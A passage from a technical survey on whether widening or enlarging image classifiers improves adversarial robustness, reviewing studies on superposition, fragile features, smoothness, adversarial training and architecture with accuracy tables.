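The complete success at full width is partly due to the task, where a formula defines the correct answer, unlike in classifying photographs. A network with a separate dimension for each class can compute the exact totals that the formula uses, so an attacker has no error to exploit.

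### Evidence from real classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its width. The overlaps between the class directions can be calculated from the weights. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255.

| Width of the inserted layer | Average overlap | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
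|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Widening the layer removed most of the overlap, leaving it close to 0.11, the value for ten directions spaced as far apart as possible. But accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points, while clean accuracy rose by 31.5. Of the images that the networks classified correctly before the attack, the share they still classified correctly under attack fell from 20% to 15%.

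The added width had a larger effect on the form of the attacks. In the narrowest networks, an attack that turned a truck into a car also shifted the scores of unrelated classes, such as horse and ship, in a pattern that the overlaps predicted. The correlation between the predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 at width 2 but only 0.16 at width 10. Attacks on the wider networks had little overlap to exploit and succeeded in some other way.

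Stevinson and colleagues use these results to argue that vulnerability is not just a lack of general capacity, since accuracy on blurred, noisy and similarly corrupted images improved with width. The results also count against width as a cure, but not decisively, because the experiment widened only one layer and features in the rest of the network could still overlap. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and say it may be secondary in networks with ample capacity.

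A wide layer can also use only a few of its dimensions. In another experiment, they removed the narrow layer, leaving 384 dimensions for ten classes, and increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts rose from 0.14 to 0.79, much as it had when they narrowed the layer. Adding units therefore helps only if training spreads the features across them.

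Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition in ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several l2 radii. Nobody knows the true features of such networks, so they used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and approximate each activation using a few of them. With the same number of directions in use, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They also found that projected gradient descent increased the number of active dictionary directions in the last layer from 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attack worked by activating many interfering features. The fast gradient sign method, a weaker attack, increased it only to 128.

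This evidence is less direct than the evidence from the toy models. Adversarial training might make activations easier to reconstruct for other reasons, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested for these. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness. The argument for width requires that test.

### When a wider network learns more features

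The argument for width assumes that the number of features stays the same as the layer grows. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, as long as many more were available. The network used the new dimensions to store features it had previously ignored, so the number of features per dimension did not change.

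If the number of stored features grows in proportion to width, added width gives no protection, even though each overlap gets smaller. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* finds that typical overlaps between well-represented features shrink like 1/√m, where m is the width. If a layer grows from 20 dimensions to 200 and always stores five features per dimension, the typical overlap falls from 0.20 to 0.06, but each feature overlaps with 999 others instead of 99. The best l2 attack shifts a reading by 2.24ε in both cases. If the attacker can instead change every feature by a fixed amount, the total interference is about three times as large in the wider layer.

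Interference ends only when the layer is wide enough to have room for every feature worth learning. A toy model can reach that width because its designer chooses the number of features, but real data may require a much wider layer. Stevinson and colleagues argue that internet text contains a long tail of rare but useful concepts, and that larger language models need larger sparse autoencoder dictionaries, which suggests that larger models represent more features. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear with enough scale, remain a constant fraction of the represented features, or increase.

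Examining single units can't show whether features interfere. Shi and colleagues point out that units responding to several unrelated features also appear in networks with capacity to spare. For example, if two features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, each unit responds to both features, but the features don't interfere as long as they are perpendicular to each other.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) counted features in classifiers of different widths, before and after adversarial training. They used a sparse autoencoder to find each feature's share of the total activation, then converted the shares into an effective number of features. Ten equally active features count as ten, and the number is lower if a few of them dominate. If robustness required less superposition, adversarial training should reduce this number in every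 network.

Adversarial training reduced the number of features only in some networks. On MNIST, the number fell in networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units but rose in networks with 512 units, even when they had to distinguish all ten digits. On CIFAR-10, Bereska and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18 from a quarter of the standard size to double. Adversarial training barely changed the number of features in the narrowest version and greatly increased it in the widest. At the standard width, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the late ones. They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks.

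This conflicts with Gorton and Lewis's interpretation of their ResNet18 results, although the two studies used different data sets and indirect measures. More features also need not mean more overlap if the layer had unused dimensions. The results show that wide networks can become more robust while representing more features, but they do not refute the idea that interference causes vulnerability.

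### Features that are fragile without overlapping

Even a network with no superposition can be easy to attack. In the linear classifier with 3,072 small weights, every pixel has its own dimension, yet changing each pixel by less than six brightness steps flips the answer. Feature averaging produces a similar weakness from perpendicular cluster means.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many adversarial examples arise from fragile features, which are patterns in the data that help identify the correct class on clean images but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. People may not notice these patterns. Training a network to be accurate does not discourage it from using them, because they lower its error on clean data.

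The best-known evidence for this account comes from training on images with wrong labels. Researchers alter a photograph of a dog, for example, until a network classifies it as a cat, then label it "cat". A new network trained only on such images still classifies many unaltered photographs correctly. A person would see only mislabelled dogs in the training images, so the alterations must contain patterns that go with cats in natural images.

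If this account is correct, extra width does not remove the problem. Giving a fragile feature its own dimension stops other features from disturbing it, but an attacker can still change the feature itself. But the relabelling experiment does not rule out interference. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations could activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, and a new network could learn from these too. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature might be robust or fragile depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the answer. A test that separates the features is more informative. When Stevinson and colleagues widened the last layer of their image classifiers, most of the vulnerability remained.

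Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combined the two accounts in a toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units. He multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them robust and those of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them fragile. He compared ordinary and adversarial training at four levels of sparsity, chosen from the range in which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. At every level, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 fragile features. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network kept all 100, although he counted a feature as kept even if its direction had a length of only 0.01.

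Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards fragile features, which leaves fewer to store. His choice of numbers makes this outcome likely. The attacker could change an input by up to 10% of the average input's length, a budget of about 0.9 when each feature is absent from 90% of inputs. A fragile feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker could erase or create one with less than a quarter of that budget. Widening the layer to 100 dimensions would remove the need for overlap but leave these features just as easy to change, and ordinary training would be even less likely to discard them.

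## Image classifiers enlarged with ordinary training

The theorems on ordinary training mostly cover shallow networks and artificial data. For deep networks and photographs, the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers enlarge a classifier, train it on clean images and attack it. Madry and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They mainly studied adversarial training, but they also trained networks of different sizes on clean images for comparison.

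### A network ten times as wide

On CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues compared a residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide, which gave it roughly a hundred times as many weights. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones.

| Test images | Accuracy at standard width | Accuracy at ten times the width |
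|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| Attacked with FGSM | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Attacked with PGD | 0.8% | 3.5% |

Madry and colleagues summarised the result as "Capacity alone helps", but they claimed this only for one-step attacks such as FGSM, and found a greater benefit at smaller perturbation radii. Against PGD, the wide network still failed on more than 96% of images. FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss, so a network whose loss is sharply curved can resist it without being robust.

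The smallest MNIST network had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in its third. Each successive network doubled all three numbers. The network sixteen times the original width reached 99.2% accuracy on clean digits, but its accuracy fell to 6.4% under FGSM at a radius of 0.3, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

Larger networks were better at resisting attacks transferred from other networks. Madry and colleagues found that the gradients of the source and target networks became less alike as capacity grew, so fewer of these attacks succeeded. This protects a network only from attackers who have no access to it.

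### How the choice of attack changes the answer

Borji repeated the experiment with 26 small convolutional networks of five designs, each with about 10,000 to 1 million parameters. He trained each network five times on clean images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then attacked it with FGSM and 20-step PGD. Performance rose with size and then levelled off, although some of the larger networks were less robust than smaller ones.

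Borji's main measure averages accuracy on clean and attacked images, so a network can improve its score just by classifying clean images better. To allow for this, he divided each network's results by its clean accuracy, which weakened the trend but did not eliminate it.

In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) multiplied the number of filters in a seven-layer network and trained each version on clean images from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. When measuring robustness, they counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. Wider networks were more resistant to FGSM and PGD but no more resistant to the Carlini-Wagner attack. Sun and colleagues concluded that capacity does not bring real robustness.

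They also found that the gradient of the loss shrank as the networks widened. A small loss gradient can reflect high confidence instead of a distant boundary. With logistic loss, the size of the gradient equals the slope of the score multiplied by 1/(1 + eˢ), where s is the score of a correctly classified example. This factor is 0.12 at s = 2 and about 0.000000002 at s = 20. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by ten raises a score of 2 to 20 and makes the loss gradient about 6 million times smaller, but it doesn't move the boundary.

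FGSM and the usual l-infinity version of PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so the gradient's size matters only when it is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. The CW attack avoids most of this problem because it works with differences between class scores. It also searches for the smallest change, measured in l2, that succeeds, whereas FGSM and PGD stay within a fixed radius, so the contrast Sun and colleagues found may partly reflect different measures of success.

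### Checking that the attacks worked

*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* reviews studies that reached conflicting conclusions. In 1993, Fu and Chen argued that removing units makes a network less sensitive to small input changes. Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2020 that overparameterisation can make networks rely more on misleading cues, such as the background of a photograph. Madry and colleagues found that larger networks were more robust, as did Borji. Ribeiro and Schön showed that extra parameters can make a linear model either more robust or more fragile.

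The review tested whether failed attacks explain the conflict by training a convolutional network and a fully connected network on MNIST, and a residual network on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths with everything else fixed. The training sets were small, with 3,000 digits and 20,000 photographs, and each test used 1,000 images.

They ran PGD with 100 steps and then AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, a third looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. They also ran software that checks for six known signs of a failing attack, such as gradients that carry no information.

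The software raised no warnings, and the larger networks had clearly lower error rates under both PGD and AutoAttack. This held for all three architectures, and robustness kept improving at sizes where clean accuracy had stopped improving. The AutoAttack result matters more because, on MNIST, PGD could not reach the largest radius in the experiment, 3.0. Its 100 steps of 0.001 per pixel add up to an l2 change of at most 2.8.

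These checks make it unlikely that the large networks' advantage in this experiment came from failed attacks. They don't resolve the whole conflict, because some of the opposing work concerns misleading cues or linear models and involves no such attacks.

Much of the remaining disagreement may come from differences in perturbation radius. For CIFAR-10, the l2 radii ran from 0.01 to 0.30. A change with an l2 length of 0.30, spread evenly over the image, moves each of the 3,072 values by about 1.4 brightness steps out of 255. The l-infinity attacks of Madry and colleagues could move every value by eight steps, for an l2 length of up to 1.74.

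Suppose widening a network moves the decision boundary for a typical image from one brightness step away to two. An attack of 1.4 steps per value would succeed on most images before the change and fail on most afterwards, while an attack of eight steps would succeed in both cases. Both experiments could therefore be right if width increases the distance to the boundary by a large proportion, but not by enough to withstand the usual test.

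### Smoothness as width grows

Other researchers have measured the steepness of trained networks without attacking them. They expected steepness to follow the same pattern as test error, which often falls, rises and falls again as a network grows (double descent). The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the network can fit every training example.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers of many widths on CIFAR-10. They also trained the convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. In some experiments, they gave 20% of the training images random labels. They left out weight decay and other explicit ways of keeping a network smooth, so that any trend would come from size. At each training image, they computed the largest rate at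 which the outputs could change as the input changed, then took the root mean square over the images.

As the networks widened, this average slope rose until the interpolation threshold and then fell. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks reached the threshold at 14 first-stage filters and the residual networks at 5. The widest networks had 64. The same pattern appeared on test images and random noise.

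Gamba and colleagues link the fall to training speed. All the networks start nearly flat and become steeper as they fit the data. Networks near the threshold need a long time to fit every example, and their slope keeps rising throughout. Much wider networks finish sooner, and their weights change less relative to their starting size.

They also prove that a network cannot be very sensitive to its inputs without being sensitive to its weights. Suppose the first layer computes Wx, and let g be the gradient of an output with respect to Wx. The gradient with respect to the weights has size ‖g‖ × ‖x‖, while the gradient with respect to the input is Wᵀg, whose length is at most ‖W‖ × ‖g‖. Hence

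slope in the input ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) × slope in the weights.

Gradient descent on small batches tends to settle on weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, which also limits the slope with respect to the input. In the experiments, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights also peaked near the interpolation threshold.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant. The lower bound is the steepest slope at any training image, and the upper bound is the product of the layers' norms. For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, both bounds rose as the networks grew to the interpolation threshold, then fell as they grew further.

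The upper bound is nearly useless for deep networks. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, it exceeded the lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude. The lower bound seems much closer to the true value. In a two-dimensional example where Khromov and Singh could sample a million points across the whole input space, the lower bound was 136, the upper bound was 389, and the steepest slope they found was 144.

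They also shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels. As long as a network could fit the noise, more noise made it steeper. When the noise exceeded the network's capacity, the network became smoother, since the best prediction for entirely random labels is a constant. Very wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did, which is consistent with the law of robustness.

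### Why a smoother network can still be easy to fool

K can fall from its peak as networks grow and still be high. When Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks on a simple set of one-dimensional signals, training multiplied the lower bound on K by 63 in a network with 256 units per hidden layer and by 40 in one with 65,536. The largest network is also not necessarily the smoothest, because networks too small to fit their data can be smoother than those at the peak.

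The distance to the boundary depends on the slope relative to the score. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 10, and this lead can shrink by at most 40 per unit of l2 distance. The boundary could be as close as 0.25. If a wider network halves the slope and keeps the same lead, this distance doubles to 0.5. An l-infinity attack of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.74 in l2 distance, so it may still succeed easily. If the wider network also halves the lead, the distance stays at 0.25.

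Slope measurements at training images can also miss steep places nearby. Khromov and Singh checked for this on CIFAR-10 by including adversarially altered training images, which raised the lower bound only slightly. Their bound therefore seems to describe steepness well, but it does not measure robust accuracy. Both studies support a modest version of the hopeful argument, that ordinary training produces smoother functions in wider networks than in networks near the threshold.

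### Accurate networks with no robust accuracy

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a standard WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer residual network ten times as wide as the basic design. The network has about 36 million parameters, or more than 700 for each CIFAR-10 training image. Its accuracy is 94.78% on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack at an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

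Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all possible images that the network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold. To sample from it, they start with random noise and change the pixels step by step to raise the network's confidence, stopping when it passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio

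(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

The ratio is about 10 for CIFAR-10 images of a single class and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the network's own samples, which look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a set fills so much of the space of images that every image, including those of other classes, lies close to it, and that this closeness causes adversarial examples.

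They illustrate the argument with a random point and a random flat ellipsoid of d dimensions inside a cube of D dimensions. Each direction perpendicular to the ellipsoid adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance between them, for a total of (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072, this is 510 for d = 10 but only 2 for d = 3,060. The limited length of the ellipsoid's axes adds further distance, and in their simulation the overall squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as d increased. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times as far as an 8/255 attack can reach, so the model illustrates the trend but does not explain why such small attacks succeed.

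The sampling method also weakens the causal argument. The search starts from random noise, which varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is fragile, a slight change to the noise is enough to reach 90% confidence, so the resulting samples still vary in almost every direction. A high participation ratio may therefore be partly a consequence of fragility.

The pattern also holds beyond CIFAR-10. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and its samples had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, which learns to match images with text from a huge collection of captioned pictures, by searching for images that matched a description such as "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as strongly as real photographs usually do. These images had a participation ratio above 135,000, compared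 with about 20 for real photographs. A string of meaningless letters gave much the same result as the real descriptions.

Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness, the more robust ones had lower participation ratios, and random points lay farther from their perceptual manifolds. Even the most robust networks had ratios of about 250, far above the value for real images. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest ratios produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

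This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. All the networks except the standard WideResNet came from research on defences, and they differ in training method, data and architecture. The standard WideResNet is more informative because it has far more parameters than training images and still has no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation radius.

### Large pretrained vision models

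Many image systems now build on large models trained by others. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked one such family, DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, by changing each pixel value by at most 3/255. 50-step PGD reduced the accuracy of the smallest model, ViT-S, from 94.89% to 0% on photographs of everyday objects. Its score for retrieving pictures of the same landmark fell from 84.46% to 0.46%.

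Belousov and colleagues mainly studied a defence that reduces the number of colours in an image and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. With some added blur, the defence kept ViT-S at 79.55% accuracy under the strongest attack in their main comparison, compared with 0.39% without the defence. However, an attacker who knows about the defence can adapt to it.

The strongest attack tested on PaliGemma, a model with 3 billion parameters that answers questions about images, reduced its accuracy from 95.94% to 70.97% on yes-or-no questions and from 77.12% to 32.70% on open-ended questions. The attack only pushed the model's internal representation of the image away from the original. A more direct attack, aimed at producing a wrong answer, would probably reduce accuracy further.

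By contrast, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that the largest DINOv2 model was the most robust of 36 models, with an average attack success rate of 10.3%, and that DINOv2-L came close behind. But that rate comes from masks, corruptions and similar changes, so it does not show that the largest DINOv2 models would resist the small, targeted changes that defeated ViT-S.

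Model size and data set size correlated at 0.59 across the 36 models, so part of any apparent benefit of size may come from data. Large pretrained models are also less overparameterised than their size suggests. DINOv2 was trained on roughly 142 million images, so DINOv2-L, with about 300 million parameters, has only about two parameters per image, and ViT-S has less than one. The failure of ViT-S is therefore only weak evidence about networks with hundreds or thousands of parameters per example.

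### What a fair test of size requires

A fair test changes only width or depth, includes sizes well beyond the interpolation threshold, and trains each size several times, since random starting weights also affect the result. Researchers need to use strong, varied attacks, including at least one that does not depend on gradients, and check for failures at every size. They should report robust accuracy separately from clean accuracy and at several radii, including the usual ones.

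| Study | Differences besides size | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | None intended | PGD |
| Borji | Filter sizes and other design details | PGD |
| Sun and colleagues | None intended | CW |
| *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* | None intended | AutoAttack, with checks for failure |
| Gamba and colleagues | None intended | Slope only |
| Khromov and Singh | None intended | Slope only |
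| Salvatore and colleagues | Data, training and architecture | AutoAttack |
| *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* | Data, training and architecture | Masks, corruptions and similar changes |
| Belousov and colleagues | Model family, training and task | Worst-case attacks |

None of these studies meets every condition. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* comes closest and found a benefit from width, but its main CIFAR-10 test used small radii and fewer than half the training images. Von Berg and colleagues also isolated width fairly well, but they measured average distance to the decision boundary instead of robust accuracy. Madry and colleagues used the standard CIFAR-10 radius and found that a roughly hundredfold increase in weights raised accuracy under PGD attack by 2.7 percentage points.

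The controlled tests also don't cover the largest networks. If its constants are close to 1, the law of robustness implies that a smooth fit to CIFAR-10 needs around 154 million parameters. The wide network of Madry and colleagues has only tens of millions. Researchers could test whether robustness changes around 154 million parameters by training networks from well below that size to well above it, all in the same way on clean CIFAR-10 images. Running AutoAttack on each network at radii from 1/255 to 8/255 would also show whether the gains at small radii ever extend to the usual 8/255.

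## Image classifiers enlarged with adversarial training

With ordinary training, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues had 3.5% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 8/255. After adversarial training at the same radius, their best network had 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, though its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Changing the training objective therefore improved robustness far more than widening the network had. Size still matters with adversarial training, because a network needs enough capacity to meet the new objective.

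### Why the objective needs capacity

Adversarial training minimises the highest loss that a permitted change to a training image can cause, averaged over the training images. If this average is close to zero, almost no permitted change to those images can fool the network.

This guarantee depends on the attack coming close to the true maximum. Madry and colleagues checked this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The attack also needs several steps. Networks trained on single-step FGSM images at a large radius learned to handle the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes, and had no robustness to PGD.

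After each attack, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights and takes a gradient descent step. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem implies that this step also lowers the maximum loss over the allowed δ, even though the worst δ shifts as the weights change. ReLU networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

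A small example shows why the objective requires a more flexible network. Suppose the points (0, 0) and (2, 0) belong to class A, and (1, 0.5) belongs to class B. A horizontal line at height 0.25 separates the classes. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.2, every point becomes a square, and the same line still separates the squares. With changes of up to 0.3, the squares still do not touch, but the lower edge of the B square is below the upper edges of the A squares on either side, so no straight line can separate them. A linear classifier can then be robust at only two of the three points, for example by answering A everywhere. A network with a few hidden units can bend its boundary around the B square and be robust at all three.

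Small networks on MNIST behaved much like this linear classifier. They learned to classify clean digits accurately, but when Madry and colleagues trained them against PGD, they gave every digit the same label. Larger networks learned to classify the attacked digits, and the loss under attack kept falling as capacity grew. Madry and colleagues' final MNIST network had 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, at a radius of 0.3. These results support the claim that robustness requires more capacity than clean accuracy, at least within one family of networks.

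### Width and the weight on stability

Researchers concluded from this work that wider networks are better. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined that belief more closely in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* They pointed out that an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies the unaltered image correctly and gives the same answer everywhere within the perturbation radius. Perturbation stability is the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the answer is right. High stability alone does not make a network useful, since a network that gives every image the same label has a stability of 100%.

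They rewrote the objective to separate these two aims:

minimise: average of [ loss(x) + λ × (maximum loss within ε − loss(x)) ].

The first term rewards clean accuracy, the second rewards stability, and the regularisation weight λ sets the balance between them. Setting λ = 1 recovers the original objective. Most of their experiments used TRADES, a popular variant whose second term penalises the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. The table shows their results for 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD at a radius of 8/255. Widths are multiples of the basic design's width. The first three rows use the λ that the inventors of TRADES recommended, and the last three use the best λ for each width.

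| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At a fixed λ, the wider networks were more accurate on clean images but less stable. Between widths 5 and 10 the two effects roughly cancelled, so a network with about four times as many weights was no more robust. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so researchers had tuned λ on small networks and reused it on large ones, and Wu and colleagues blamed this practice for the lack of improvement. When they raised λ along with the width, the widest network became the most robust.

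With the best λ, stability was about 72% at every width, so widening the network improved robust accuracy only by raising clean accuracy. Most of the improvement came before width 5, and going from width 5 to width 10 added only 0.8 percentage points. In the original form of adversarial training, tuning λ mattered more than width. Raising λ from 1 to 2 increased the widest network's robust accuracy from 50.1% to 55.8%.

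The loss of stability at fixed λ is also less concerning because it came mainly from a drop in consistent mistakes. The share of images on which a network is stable but wrong equals its stability minus its robust accuracy. At λ = 6, this share fell from 21.5% at width 1 to 13.1% at width 10, which is more than the total fall in stability. Among images that the networks classified correctly before the attack, the share still classified correctly under attack barely changed, from 63% to 64%.

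Wu and colleagues explained the trend with the kernel-regime bound that Zhu and colleagues later improved. They also measured the steepest loss gradient that the attack encountered during adversarial training, which is better evidence than the bound. This gradient was generally larger in wider networks.

Width Adjusted Regularization avoids a separate search for λ at each width. It finds the best λ for a thin network, records the ratio between the two terms of the objective at the end of training, and then adjusts λ while training the wide network to maintain that ratio. For the network of width 10, this method settled on λ = 16.4 and reached 56.5% robust accuracy in 50 GPU-hours, including the tuning of the thin network. An exhaustive search took 192 GPU-hours and reached 56.4%. Under AutoAttack, the network trained with Width Adjusted Regularization scored 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for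 standard TRADES on the same architecture.

### Where to put the capacity

A WideResNet has three stages, each a stack of blocks. The number of filters per layer doubles from each stage to the next, so a block in the last stage has about 16 times as many weights as a block in the first. To study the effect of depth, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, adversarially trained networks with every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage, 125 in all, and tested them on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD.

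The number of parameters predicted robustness poorly. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million, and among those with about 20 million, robust accuracy varied by around 6 percentage points. The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. The standard design, with five blocks in each stage, had twice as many parameters and ranked 45th.

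When Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, adding blocks to either of the first two stages raised robust accuracy, while adding them to the last stage lowered it. Width had a similar effect. Cutting the last stage to 40% of its usual width raised robust accuracy to about 54–55%, with only 17 million parameters. Removing that stage completely lowered robust accuracy by 2 points, so the network needs some capacity there.

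They then scaled this improved design up and down, keeping its proportions.

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 4.3 million | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| 17 million | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 38 million | 87.7% | 55.3% |
| 68 million | 88.1% | 55.4% |

The first fourfold increase in parameters added 3.2 points of robust accuracy, and the next sixteenfold increase added 1.3. This is one of the cleanest tests of network size with a defence in place, because the data and training method stayed the same. But keeping them the same may also have limited the large networks. The training set had only 50,000 images, and nobody retuned the balance between accuracy and stability for each size, although Boxi Wu's group had recommended doing so the year before.

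Huang and colleagues suggest that the last stage matters because it is closest to the output and so affects the whole network's steepness most directly. When they narrowed the last stage, the network's steepness measured under attack fell. Narrowing the first stage made that stage less steep but did not have the same effect on the whole network.

The rule also improved other architectures and training methods, though its gains on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack were mostly between about 0.5 and 1.6 points. Architecture could matter more than size. A DenseNet with 7 million parameters, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, had an accuracy of 50.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.2% for a WideResNet with 66 million parameters after the same kind of training.

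*RobArch* (2023) found a similar pattern in four-stage networks based on ResNet-50. Networks were more robust when depth increased from stage to stage until the last, which was much shallower. Networks with five or six stages were significantly less robust than those with four. Combining the best individual settings did not produce the best network, so finding it still requires a search, which these rules can guide.

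### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, a large network can usually keep fitting its training images without getting much worse on new ones. Adversarial training, however, leads to robust overfitting, a decline in robust test accuracy late in training that Rice, Wong and Kolter observed.

Huang and colleagues measured the decline by testing each network both at its best point and at the end of training. The AutoAttack accuracy of their 66-million-parameter WideResNet fell from 49.2% to 46.1%, but its clean accuracy fell by only half a point, so a researcher tracking clean accuracy alone would hardly have noticed. VGG-11, an older design with 9 million parameters, lost 2.6 points of AutoAttack accuracy, which shows that the problem is not limited to very large networks.

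Boxi Wu's group traced the decline to stability, which worsens throughout training because a network starts by giving nearly every image the same answer and has to stop doing so to learn. At first, clean accuracy rises enough to outweigh the loss of stability, but later it has little room to improve, and robust accuracy falls along with stability.

This account does not fully explain why the network becomes unstable on new images while it stays stable on old ones. A shortage of data is one likely reason, since learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. Consistent with this, when Huang and colleagues added 500,000 images and used a training method designed for them, the same WideResNet scored 61.0% at its best point and 60.9% at the end. Fu and Wang's kernel analysis offers another reason, which is that long adversarial training of a very wide network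 ends at the same function as ordinary training.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, and another common one is to average the weights over the course of training. Either can change a comparison between networks of different sizes, because a network tested after its robustness has peaked looks less robust than it could have been.

### Data against size

If large networks overfit because they have too little data, adding parameters alone should help little. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, by Prach and Lampert, tested the effect of dataset size using networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, which makes robust accuracy easy to certify. They trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and adjusted the number of passes over the data so that every run used the same computation. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy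 at an l2 radius of 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.

Prach and Lampert also checked whether the networks were too small. A fully connected network trained for 3,000 passes without random cropping or flipping of the images reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual one. Its accuracy on test images was far lower. They conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, although they expect larger networks to help once the data set is a few orders of magnitude larger. They did not vary network size systematically, so the evidence against a benefit from size is indirect.

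Another of their experiments suggests why robust learning needs so much data. They removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy on what remained. A robust classifier cannot rely on such faint patterns, because an attacker can overwrite them with a small change. The strongest patterns generalised much less well. An ordinary network trained on only the 16 directions with the most variation, which contain 72% of it, fit at least 99% of the training images but classified only about 43% of test images correctly.

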